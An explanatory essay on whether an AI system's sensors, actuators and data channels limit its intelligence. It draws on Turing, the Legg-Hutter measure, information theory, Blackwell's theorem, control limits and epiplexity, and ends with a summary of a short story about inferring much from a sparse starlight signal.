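# Do sensors, actuators and data channels limit how intelligent an AI system can be?

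## The argument and the three things it could mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program, with the hardware that runs it, that takes in information and produces outputs such as text, decisions or movements. What it can take in and put out depends on its connections. For example, a self-driving car has cameras and a steering motor, while a spam filter receives the mail that arrives at one server and can move messages between folders. A common argument holds that a machine can process only the information it can receive, so its connections limit its intelligence, however much computing power it has. Parts of this argument are plainly true, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what "intelligence" means, which the usual wording leaves open.

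A sensor turns some state of the world into a signal the system can process, as a microphone does with sound. An actuator is anything through which the system's output changes the world, such as a motor or a command that makes other software delete a file. A data channel is any route by which information reaches or leaves the system, including files, network access, conversation and the material the system learned from. Together these usually form a loop. The system acts, something in the world changes, a signal about the change comes back, and the next action depends on that signal.

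### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Whatever a system learns about the world reaches it through its sensors and data channels, and whatever it does to the world goes out through its actuators and data channels.
2. Each of these connections carries only certain kinds of signal, and only so much in a given time.
3. So there are facts the system cannot learn and effects it cannot produce.
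4. A system can be no more intelligent than the range of things it can learn and do.
5. Therefore its connections put a ceiling on its intelligence, and only new connections can raise that ceiling.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Premise 2 is a matter of engineering and physics, and information theory can quantify it. Step 3 follows, but it is weaker than it looks because it doesn't specify *which* facts are out of reach. A system with no rain sensor can still learn that it is raining if somebody types "it's raining". The range of subjects a channel's signals can be about is usually much wider than the kind of signal it carries (here, letters).

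That leaves premise 4, which does most of the work and gets the least defence.

### One system and its channels

A chat assistant with web search, like most current AI systems, contains a language model, which is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Suppose a user asks the assistant whether a ferry will run tomorrow. The question arrives through a data channel. The model produces a search query, and other software sends it to a search engine. The query is an actuator command in the broad sense, because it causes a machine somewhere else to do something. The search returns web pages, including a timetable and a storm warning. The warning affects what the model produces next, which might be a second query about the weather. The assistant then answers, and the user stays at home.

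This example has no camera or motor, yet the loop closed twice, once when the system's output changed its next input and once when another output changed what a person did. The user can also serve as a sensor by walking down to the quay and typing in what the notice board says.

People did this job for computers long before chat assistants existed. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, an early computer design, the British mathematician Alan Turing described staff who would feed the machine punched cards, gather the data it needed, and in effect "take the place of limbs". He expected mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs to replace them in time. For example, a device could follow a curve on paper and read off the values, work that clerks had until then done by eye.

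The assistant's largest channel is its training data, which the user never sees because that channel closes before the conversation starts. Training data is a store of other people's observations, since somebody wrote each sentence in it, often after seeing or measuring something or reading someone who had.

Such stores are also old. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) give the example of printed ephemerides, tables of astronomical sightings that, together with the compass and the sextant, made long-distance navigation more accurate. A captain who used such a table relied on observations made by strangers. They call this dependence on what others have learned a "community of knowledge", and they credit written language with making it global. A language model draws on the same kind of store, since it has never seen the sea but was trained on text by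 many people who had.

Training data has obvious faults as a channel. It runs one way, so the model cannot get a writer to go back and look again. It stops at some date, which is a large part of why the assistant needs web search. It also holds only what people wrote down. But training data is nearly all the input the assistant has ever received, and describing that input as "a text box" leaves it out.

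### Knowing, bringing about, reasoning

Premise 4 could mean that channels limit what a system can *know*, what it can *bring about*, or how well it can *reason and learn*. A system can be limited in one of these ways without being limited in the others, which is easier to see in a person than in a machine.

A good physicist locked in a windowless library cannot know whether it is raining or whether a laboratory has just announced a new particle. She can also do little to affect the world outside, because she cannot run an experiment or phone a colleague. But if a derivation in one of the books has a sign error, she will find it as quickly as she would have before she was locked in. A newspaper pushed under the door would add to her knowledge but not to her skill. Similarly, live readings from a particle detector would not make someone who never learned algebra a better reasoner. So channels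 could limit what a system knows without limiting how well it reasons.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) discuss a 1921 definition that equates intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed. They ask whether a library or the internet would then be intelligent. They think knowledge counts only if its owner can use it effectively for some purpose. The library holds far more facts than the physicist imprisoned in it, but it cannot do anything with them.

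The same test works on the chat assistant. If web search is switched off, the assistant can no longer look up tomorrow's storm warning or send queries anywhere. Its neural network has not changed, and it can still solve a quadratic equation as well as before.

The physicist in the library gained her skill from teachers, from laboratories and by dropping things as a child. The example therefore distinguishes her present ability from her present connections, but it does not show that the ability could have grown without rich connections in the past. It leaves open the stronger claim that no mind can develop without a body, which needs its own arguments.

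The word "learn" is also ambiguous. In the library she will learn less about this week's news than a mediocre physicist with a television, because less of it reaches her. But she may learn more from one newspaper than he does from a month of broadcasts. A channel clearly limits the total amount a system can learn about the outside world, but it does not in the same way limit how much the system learns from each observation, which is closer to what people mean by a quick learner.

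Finally, some channels connect to other computers. Access to a calculator makes the assistant's arithmetic more reliable, but whether the assistant itself then reasons better or is only getting outside help depends on whether the calculator counts as part of the system.

### Turing's bet on a brain without a body

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing considered how much contact with the world a thinking machine needs. He imagined replacing a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", all controlled from a distance by a very large computer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks stresses in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine. Turing rejected the plan because it would be too slow and impractical. He also noted that even this machine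 would have no contact with food, sex or sport.

Turing proposed to see what a "brain" more or less without a body could do. He listed five fields: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He favoured fields that need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five, but it seemed to him to rely too heavily on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Brooks says that games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of AI research in its first decade.

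Turing's 1947 lecture helps explain the choice. He estimated the memory of a human brain at about ten billion binary digits, and guessed that most of it was used for remembering visual impressions and in other comparatively wasteful ways. He thought a few million digits might be enough for real progress in a narrow field like chess. He also thought a machine needed contact with human beings to adapt to their standards, and chess was convenient because the opponent's moves provided that contact automatically. A chess move carries very little information, since there are only a few dozen legal options at most turns, and the machine doesn't need a camera to receive it.

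By 1950 Turing wanted people to try both the chess approach and another, in which a machine would be given "the best sense organs that money can buy" and brought up to use English much as a child is. He said he did not know which was right. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) traces a line of present-day work on sociable robots to the second suggestion. Turing did not much mind which senses a machine had. He took the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow.

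His doubt about language has not held up. Pothos and Widdows judge the linguistic competence of most chatbots to be mostly equivalent to that of people, though they say it is unclear how much understanding lies behind it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, an OpenAI language model with no body, on tasks adapted from human ability tests and gave it full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics.

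A defender of the ceiling argument can correctly reply that sense organs did contribute to this success, because the people who wrote the training text had them. But this reply concedes that a machine can learn from observations made by others, so knowing which sensors it has is little help in predicting what it can learn.

### A measure that fixes the channels in advance

So far "intelligence" has meant whatever a reader takes it to mean. Legg and Hutter offer an exact definition, and it has an unexpected consequence for the argument. In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make that mathematical they set up a loop. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going, and the agent sends back an action. Actions come from a fixed finite set, for instance left, right, up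 and down. Observations and rewards come from another fixed finite set. The score of an agent π is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight in the score, so an environment that takes ten more digits counts about a thousandth as much. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. A chess computer scores very low because it excels in one environment and fails in nearly all the others. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program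 can compute K in general.

Two of their small examples bear directly on whether channels limit how intelligent an agent can be. In one, the agent can only choose "up" or "down", and the observation is always blank. The agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. A simple agent that keeps statistics on single actions never learns to alternate, but one that also remembers its last two steps does. This toy example shows that two agents with identical channels can differ in intelligence, even when the channels carry almost no information.

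The other example is a guessing game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to say "one" every time, which is right in half the rounds and earns an average of 50 cents a round. No agent, however intelligent, can beat that average, because nothing it observes before the guess carries information about the toss. A fast enough camera pointed at the spinning coins would raise the winnings. The missing sensor therefore puts a real limit on what the player can know and earn, but an agent that says "one" every time already plays the game perfectly.

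Strictly, adding the camera would not raise the agent's score under the formula. The sets of possible observations and actions are fixed before the sum begins, so a wider set makes a different test. Legg and Hutter present their definition as very general about sensors and actuators, and it does allow any finite sets of observations and actions. But it compares agents given their channels, so it cannot express the claim that a system became more intelligent by acquiring a new one. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score all that well, since so much of the human brain specialises in signals from human sense organs.

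Researchers still use the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, but warns that two agents with similar scores may be good at very different things. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments.

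### Whether general intelligence includes a pair of hands

Most of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on whether those tasks include physical ones, and the conclusion of the ceiling argument depends on the definition.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and found that most concern non-physical tasks. Their own scheme grades systems by how well they perform, relative to skilled adults, on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite. They also want a definition to rest on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a capable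 system connected to nothing could still qualify. They concede that a body might turn out to be necessary for acquiring the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks demand. A 2026 follow-up from the company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, again bases its measure on human cognition.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the distinction more explicitly. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they exclude motor skills and touch because their definition concerns the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Their score has ten parts worth ten points each, including knowledge, reasoning, several kinds of memory, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

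The distinction is less clear than the quotation suggests, because two of the ten parts are visual and auditory processing. A text-only system gets zero on both, so it can't score above 80 however well it thinks. GPT-4 got zero on both, while GPT-5 got four points for vision and six for hearing. Those ten points account for a third of the rise between the two models. But the largest gap in both profiles was long-term storage of new memories, where each model got zero, and adding a camera would not fix that.

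The ten parts leave out smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement and motor skill, but psychology did not require this. The theory of human abilities they draw on includes all four, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists them among its sixteen broad abilities.

A sceptic may suspect that people narrowed the definition of AGI to match what machines could do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this suspicion some support in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She says common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

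Some researchers have kept the physical part. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests of general intelligence, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues point out that this requires a robot. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) lays out five levels for robots, modeled on those for self-driving cars. *Physical AI* (2026) aims for a "physical AGI" that must "act effectively across tasks, environments, and embodiments" and pick up further skills when its existing knowledge falls short. By that standard, a system with no physical actuators fails, and premise 4 of the ceiling argument is true by definition. But we still wouldn't know whether the system could find the sign error in the library book.

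*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) is at the opposite end. Its working definition is the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information". Under this definition, a shortage of information cannot count against a system's intelligence, because the definition assumes the system has enough. Bakshi still argues that larger models and more data cannot produce AGI by themselves. He thinks one of the things they lack is grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things the symbols stand for.

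## What a channel limits and what computation can add

Engineers can calculate the limit described in premise 2 of the ceiling argument, that each connection carries only a certain amount of information in a given time. Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures information in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. The entropy of a quantity X, written H(X), is the uncertainty about X, also measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss that comes up heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

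The mutual information between X and some signal Y is the amount of uncertainty about X that disappears, on average, when somebody sees Y:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

### Why analysis adds no information about the world

Let X be some state of the world, Y a sensor reading, and Z anything that a system computes from Y alone. The data processing inequality is

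$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

So no amount of analysis can make a reading carry more information about the world than it did when it arrived.

This is because Y and Z together carry the same total information about X, whichever someone sees first. Someone who sees Y first gets I(X;Y), and Z then adds nothing, because anyone who has Y could have computed Z. Someone who sees Z first gets I(X;Z), and Y may then add something but can't take anything away. Since the two totals are equal, I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y). The argument still works if the computation uses random numbers, as long as they have nothing to do with X.

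Suppose a sensor reports how a fair coin landed and is wrong one time in ten, at random. Before the reading, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, the reported side has a 90% chance of being correct, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the reading carries 0.531 bits of information. The best policy is to accept the reading, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and more computing power cannot raise that rate.

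Two more readings can raise accuracy above 90% if the errors are independent. The system goes with the majority of the three readings, so it is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the system is right 97.2% of the time. If the errors all come from the same scratch on the lens, the second and third readings repeat the first, and accuracy stays at 90%.

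The three readings together carry 0.862 bits, well under three times the 0.531 bits in one reading, because much of their information overlaps. Taking a majority vote is a computation, and it keeps only 0.816 of the 0.862 bits because it discards whether the vote was unanimous. Three matching readings are right 729 times in 730, while a two-to-one split is right only nine times in ten. Discarding this difference doesn't make a system worse at naming the side, but it does make it worse at deciding how much money to bet on it.

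The inequality supports the ceiling argument less than it seems to. It limits how much information one reading can provide, but a system that can take more readings can get past that limit, so the main constraint is often time. The inequality also assumes that the system works "from Y alone". When the chat assistant reads a storm warning and concludes that the ferry won't run, it combines the warning with what its training data contained about ferries. The inequality then applies to all its channels together, including the training data it received before the conversation started.

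### When one sensor is better than another

A sensor that carries more bits than another can still be less useful for some decisions. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the American statistician David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. By Blackwell's theorem, this is true exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. For sensors, this means somebody could produce the second sensor's readings by adding noise to the first sensor's readings, without observing the world again.

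Blackwell's 1951 proof of the full equivalence covered only worlds with two possible states, such as the coin. Other mathematicians then extended the result. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that also covered experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Half of the theorem is easy to show with the coin sensor that has 10% errors and a second one that has 20% errors. The owner of the better sensor can imitate the worse one by reversing one reading in eight at random, which raises the error rate to exactly 20%. She can therefore always do at least as well as the owner of the worse sensor.

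Conversely, if no added noise turns the first sensor into the second, the second must be strictly better for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this geometrically. The results a person can achieve with the first sensor form a convex set, meaning a shape without dents. Some result achievable with the second sensor lies outside that set, and a flat surface separating that result from the set gives the payoffs of a decision in which the second sensor does better.

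For example, the 10% sensor is better for guessing the side than a heads detector that never fires on tails but misses half of all heads. It is right 90% of the time, against 75%, and carries more information, 0.531 bits against 0.311. But the heads detector is better for a player offered an optional bet that pays £1 for a correct call of "heads" and loses £100 for a wrong one. With the 10% sensor, she should always decline, because a one-in-ten chance of losing £100 outweighs a nine-in-ten chance of winning £1. With the heads detector, she can bet whenever it fires, which happens on a quarter of tosses, and earn an average of 25p a toss.

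So a channel that carries more bits can be less useful. Rauh (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, found that this can happen even when the channel with fewer bits is a coarser version of the other, made by merging some states of the world before they enter the channel. The coarser channel is better for some decisions, although intuition suggests that coarsening can only do harm.

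*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Blackwell's ranking is a partial order because it leaves many pairs of sensors unranked. This makes it hard to speak of a single ceiling that connections put on a system. Unless one set of connections can imitate the other, which set is better depends on the decision the system has to make.

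### The bit that can only be kept or flipped

A similar theorem covers what a system can bring about. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured control by the entropy a controller removes from whatever it controls. For example, shutting a valve, whatever its starting position, reduces the uncertainty about its position to zero. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than removing entropy, but they regard the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite.

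Some controllers work without feedback. A hand brake does the same thing whatever the car is doing. A thermostat uses feedback, because what it does depends on a reading. In Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* the main result is

$$\Delta H_{\text{feedback}} \le \Delta H_{\text{no feedback}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy a controller with feedback removes. The first term on the right is the most entropy the same actuators could remove without a sensor reading. The second, I(X;C), is the mutual information between the initial state X and the controller's setting C, which depends on the reading. Each bit the sensor gathers therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

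The proof treats a controller with feedback as a collection of controllers without feedback, one for each possible reading. A reading narrows down the state, which on average lowers the uncertainty about it by I(X;C). The action that follows is a blind action on this narrower range of states, so by definition it can't remove more uncertainty than the best blind action does.

Their example is a single bit, 0 or 1, and a controller that can only keep it as it is or flip it. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be either, and the goal is to make it 0. Without a sensor, the controller can't make 0 any more likely, because flipping a random bit gives another random bit. With a perfect sensor, it flips the bit whenever the reading is 1, so the bit always ends at 0, which removes the full bit of uncertainty.

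Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives the same controller a noisy sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, as in the coin example, the bit ends at 0 nine times in ten. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so the controller has removed 0.531 bits, as much as the sensor supplied. No controller could remove more with that sensor and those two actions, but a better actuator can make up for a missing sensor. If the controller had a reset button that forced the bit to 0 from either state, it would not need a sensor.

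Entropy is a crude measure of success, though. If the sensor is always wrong, the same rule always leaves the bit at 1. The uncertainty is zero and the controller meets the bound perfectly, but it never reaches its goal. A designer who knows about the fault only has to reverse the rule to fix this.

Another of their examples shows how much can depend on the rule when the sensor and actuator stay the same. An object has drifted from its target by a random distance, and the sensor's errors are typically as large as the drift. The obvious rule, moving the object back by the full reading, replaces the drift with the sensor's error and leaves the object typically as far from the target as before. Moving it back by *half* the reading cuts the average squared distance from the target in half. If both the drift and the errors follow a bell curve, this removes half a bit of uncertainty about the object's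 position. Half a bit is also all the information the sensor provides, so only the second rule reaches the bound that applies to both.

Cao and Feito (2012) point out in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that the bound covers a single action. Over a series of actions, only new information lowers the entropy further, so a reading that repeats an earlier one contributes nothing. They also say that there is still no general theory of how much *performance* improves with information. One device they discuss makes microscopic particles drift by switching a force on and off. Its extra speed grows at most with the square root of the information per step, while its extra power grows at most in proportion to that information.

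### Information that nobody has time to use

All these theorems assume that whoever receives the data makes perfect use of it, however long that takes. Real systems have limited time. Suppose someone picks two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and publishes their product. Only one pair of primes gives that product, so in Shannon's sense the product carries complete information about the pair. A person with a laptop still learns almost nothing about the primes, because she lacks the computing power to factor the product.

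The theorems also count all bits equally. Most of the bits in a photo of a cat specify the exact brightness of each pixel, including random specks from the camera, and few describe what cats look like. A learner that memorised the specks would take in many bits but learn very little about cats.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that deals with both problems. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. To define it, they consider all programs P that assign a probability to every possible data set and finish within a time limit T. They then pick the best one:

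$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the actual data X using the program, and it is large when the program gives the data a low probability. A longer program lowers the total only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds in the first. The epiplexity of the data, S_T(X), is the length of the program with the smallest total, and the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the second term for that program. Roughly, epiplexity measures the pattern in the data and time-bounded entropy measures the noise, as they appear to someone with time limit T.

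A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity. A record of a million fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability.

A cryptographic pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. By Shannon's measure, the string contains only as much information as the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with realistic computing time, the string has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy for its length and almost no epiplexity. For this observer, a fixed computation has greatly increased the amount of randomness but added almost nothing to learn.

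### Reading epiplexity off a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. During training, engineers track a network's loss, which for a model that predicts data is the number of bits it would take to encode the next piece of data given the model's prediction. The loss falls as the network learns. The simpler of their two estimates is the area between the loss curve and its final level:

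$$|P| \approx \sum_{i} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)} \right)$$

Z_i is the i-th piece of training data and P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits to 2 bits per token (a short piece of data, such as part of a word) over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling over a long stretch of training. It is zero on random data, where the loss never falls, and small on very simple data, where the loss falls at once and then stays flat.

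Finzi and colleagues say that this estimate isn't rigorous. Their second method trains a "student" network on data that a "teacher" network generates, and adds up how much the two networks' predictions differ at each step. It gives a proper code for the trained network, but is typically two to ten times slower. The first estimate is usually several times larger than the second, so the absolute numbers are not very reliable, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both methods need too much computation to provide a signal for training a network directly.

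### Three rules for a row of cells

Their clearest experiment uses cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

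| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly to its best value | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

In all three cases the first row completely determines the last, so by Shannon's measure no uncertainty remains. Someone with enough time could work out the last row by applying the rule 48 times. For the trained networks, however, the three tasks were very different. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and rule 54 produces structures that move and collide in partly predictable ways. The programs that generated the three data sets are almost identical in length, so no one could have predicted from program length or Shannon's measure which data set was worth learning from.

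Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that can write out intermediate rows first. Below a certain amount of computing power, direct prediction worked better, and it relied on many learned regularities in how the moving structures behave. Above that amount, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the simple rule and had enough computing power to run it. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply. Epiplexity therefore depends on both the data and the observer, and a more powerful observer may find less to learn. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data.

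Even the order of the data can matter. In one experiment, two groups of networks received the same chess games through the same channel, but in different formats. One format gave the moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The second is harder to predict, because the network has to work out how the game could have reached that position. It had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on it were later clearly better at judging which player had the stronger position, though no better at solving chess puzzles.

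### AlphaZero and synthetic data

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and became better than any human player. The rules fit on about a page, and the learning algorithm is also short. In the classical theories, a fixed computation can't add more information than the length of its program, so the finished player should contain very little information. Yet it needs megabytes of stored numbers, and people have learned new things about chess from such programs.

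Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by dropping the assumption of unlimited computation. The short description and the finished player would be equivalent only to an observer who could run AlphaZero's training instantly. Anybody else needs thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips to get from the description to the player.

AlphaZero is a strong counterexample to the claim that a system needs rich sensors to become highly skilled. It had no camera, no records of human games and no contact with anything outside its simulated board. But chess is a favourable case, because its rules completely describe the world that AlphaZero had to master, and no one can write such a description for a physical setting like a kitchen.

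The same reasoning applies to synthetic data, which is training data that a program generates. Developers use it when they run short of natural data, and Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which it made models more capable. A learner with limited computation may benefit from synthetic data that spells out the consequences of data it already has. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what data computed from older data can contain about the world. Finzi and colleagues suggest generating synthetic data with processes that are hard to run backwards, because a process that is easy to reverse, like rule 15, leaves little to discover.

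*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies this to simulated market crashes. A risk model can learn how crises unfold from a simulator because it sees only the price paths and has to discover the regularities in them. If the model also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those paths can collapse, since nothing is left to discover. The data processing inequality still limits what such training can achieve. If the programmers wrongly assumed that panics end within a week, training on more simulated panics won't reveal the mistake.

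*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) is a little misleading when it describes a related measure, predictive V-information, as letting computation "create" information in violation of the data processing inequality. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and it still holds. Computation can increase *usable* information, a different quantity that depends on who is using it.

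### More bits in images, more structure in text

More information does not always mean more learnable structure, which weakens the common argument that a machine needs cameras because they supply much more data than a keyboard. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small colour images, using the same number of tokens and the same computing budget for each. The images contained the most information in total but the least epiplexity, or learnable structure. Over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess, but even in text it was only a tiny fraction of the total information.

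They also used scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, to extrapolate to a trillion tokens and roughly the computing power used to train Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. Text again came out highest. They think this helps explain why training on text has produced skills that carry over to many other tasks, including robot control, while training on images has not done so to the same extent.

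I would not be too quick to conclude from this that cameras are unimportant.

The result depends on the image encoding, and an encoding that groups pixels into larger units raised the estimate considerably. Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model absorbs regardless of what that structure is about, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee good performance on a particular task. A robot that has to find a cup on a table needs to know where that cup is, and a single photo of the table will help it more than a library of books would. Still, the comparison undermines the habit of estimating how much a system can learn by counting the bits it receives.

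### A proof that needed no new measurements

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, rather than as an ordinary paper.

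A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. The proof's only direct dependency is Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, or basic assumptions. On 25 November other people at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed checking too.

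None of those assumptions is a telescope reading or a laboratory result. The hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians already had, so in Shannon's terms it carried no information, and an observer with unlimited computation would have been certain of it all along. Human mathematicians worked on it for more than a century and a half without settling it because they lacked the right chain of reasoning, which a new sensor would not have supplied.

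The proof did depend on channels in another way, so it didn't come from computation alone. Claude learned mathematics from text that people had written, Alpöge guided the work, and the Lean code uses many published results. But those inputs were available to many mathematicians who didn't find the proof. So, contrary to the ceiling argument, even what a system can *know* depends on more than what its channels deliver, since some knowledge consists of consequences that nobody has yet drawn.

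### Where computation cannot help

If a system's input Y carries no information about a fact X, so that I(X;Y) = 0, then by the data processing inequality nothing computed from Y alone carries any either. AlphaZero couldn't find out who won yesterday's match in another city, however long it played itself. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis still couldn't work out whether tomorrow's ferry will run without some information relevant to the ferry.

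Codes show the difference between information that is hard to extract and information that isn't there. Enough computation would break many codes in everyday use, just as it would factor the product of two primes. With a one-time pad, by contrast, the sender combines the message with a random key that is just as long, and uses the key only once. Every possible message of that length then fits the coded text equally well, so someone who intercepts the text and has no other information about the key learns nothing about the message except its length, even with an infinitely fast computer.

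One experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows both kinds of limit. They applied rule 30 four times to random rows of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained a network to predict the result from the rest. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits. More training could not lower it, because the input contained no information about the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as if the network had to try every combination of hidden cells and rule out the ones that didn't fit.

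In that experiment the researchers knew what they had hidden. Outside the laboratory it is often hard to tell whether a system lacks the information it needs or the computation to extract it. A pseudorandom string passes every feasible test for randomness even though a short seed produced all of it, so failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that there is none. To establish that a fact is beyond a system's reach, one has to show that all the system's channels together, including its training data, carry no information about that fact.

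## How much can be inferred from a few observations

Even a slow data channel can carry some information about many things, so how much a system learns through it depends on how much the system can infer from each observation as well as on the channel's bandwidth. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a short story, *That Alien Message*, to argue that people greatly underestimate how much can be inferred from each observation.

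### A picture sent by starlight

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, about one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Each star either brightens or dims, so each change carries one bit.

The bits fall into groups of 32. After 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, the sequence starts to approximately repeat. This suggests a picture, because each row of a picture tends to resemble the row above it. The bits from the stars stop after about a month and a half, when people have received 256 rows of 512 groups, or 4,194,304 bits.

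After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the picture as a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, the other as a cellular automaton. To guard against theories that merely fit the data they were built on, people show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well their theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and within 128 bits it clearly fits the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automaton theories. The third picture shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as people expect. In the end the humans understand the senders well enough to outwit them.

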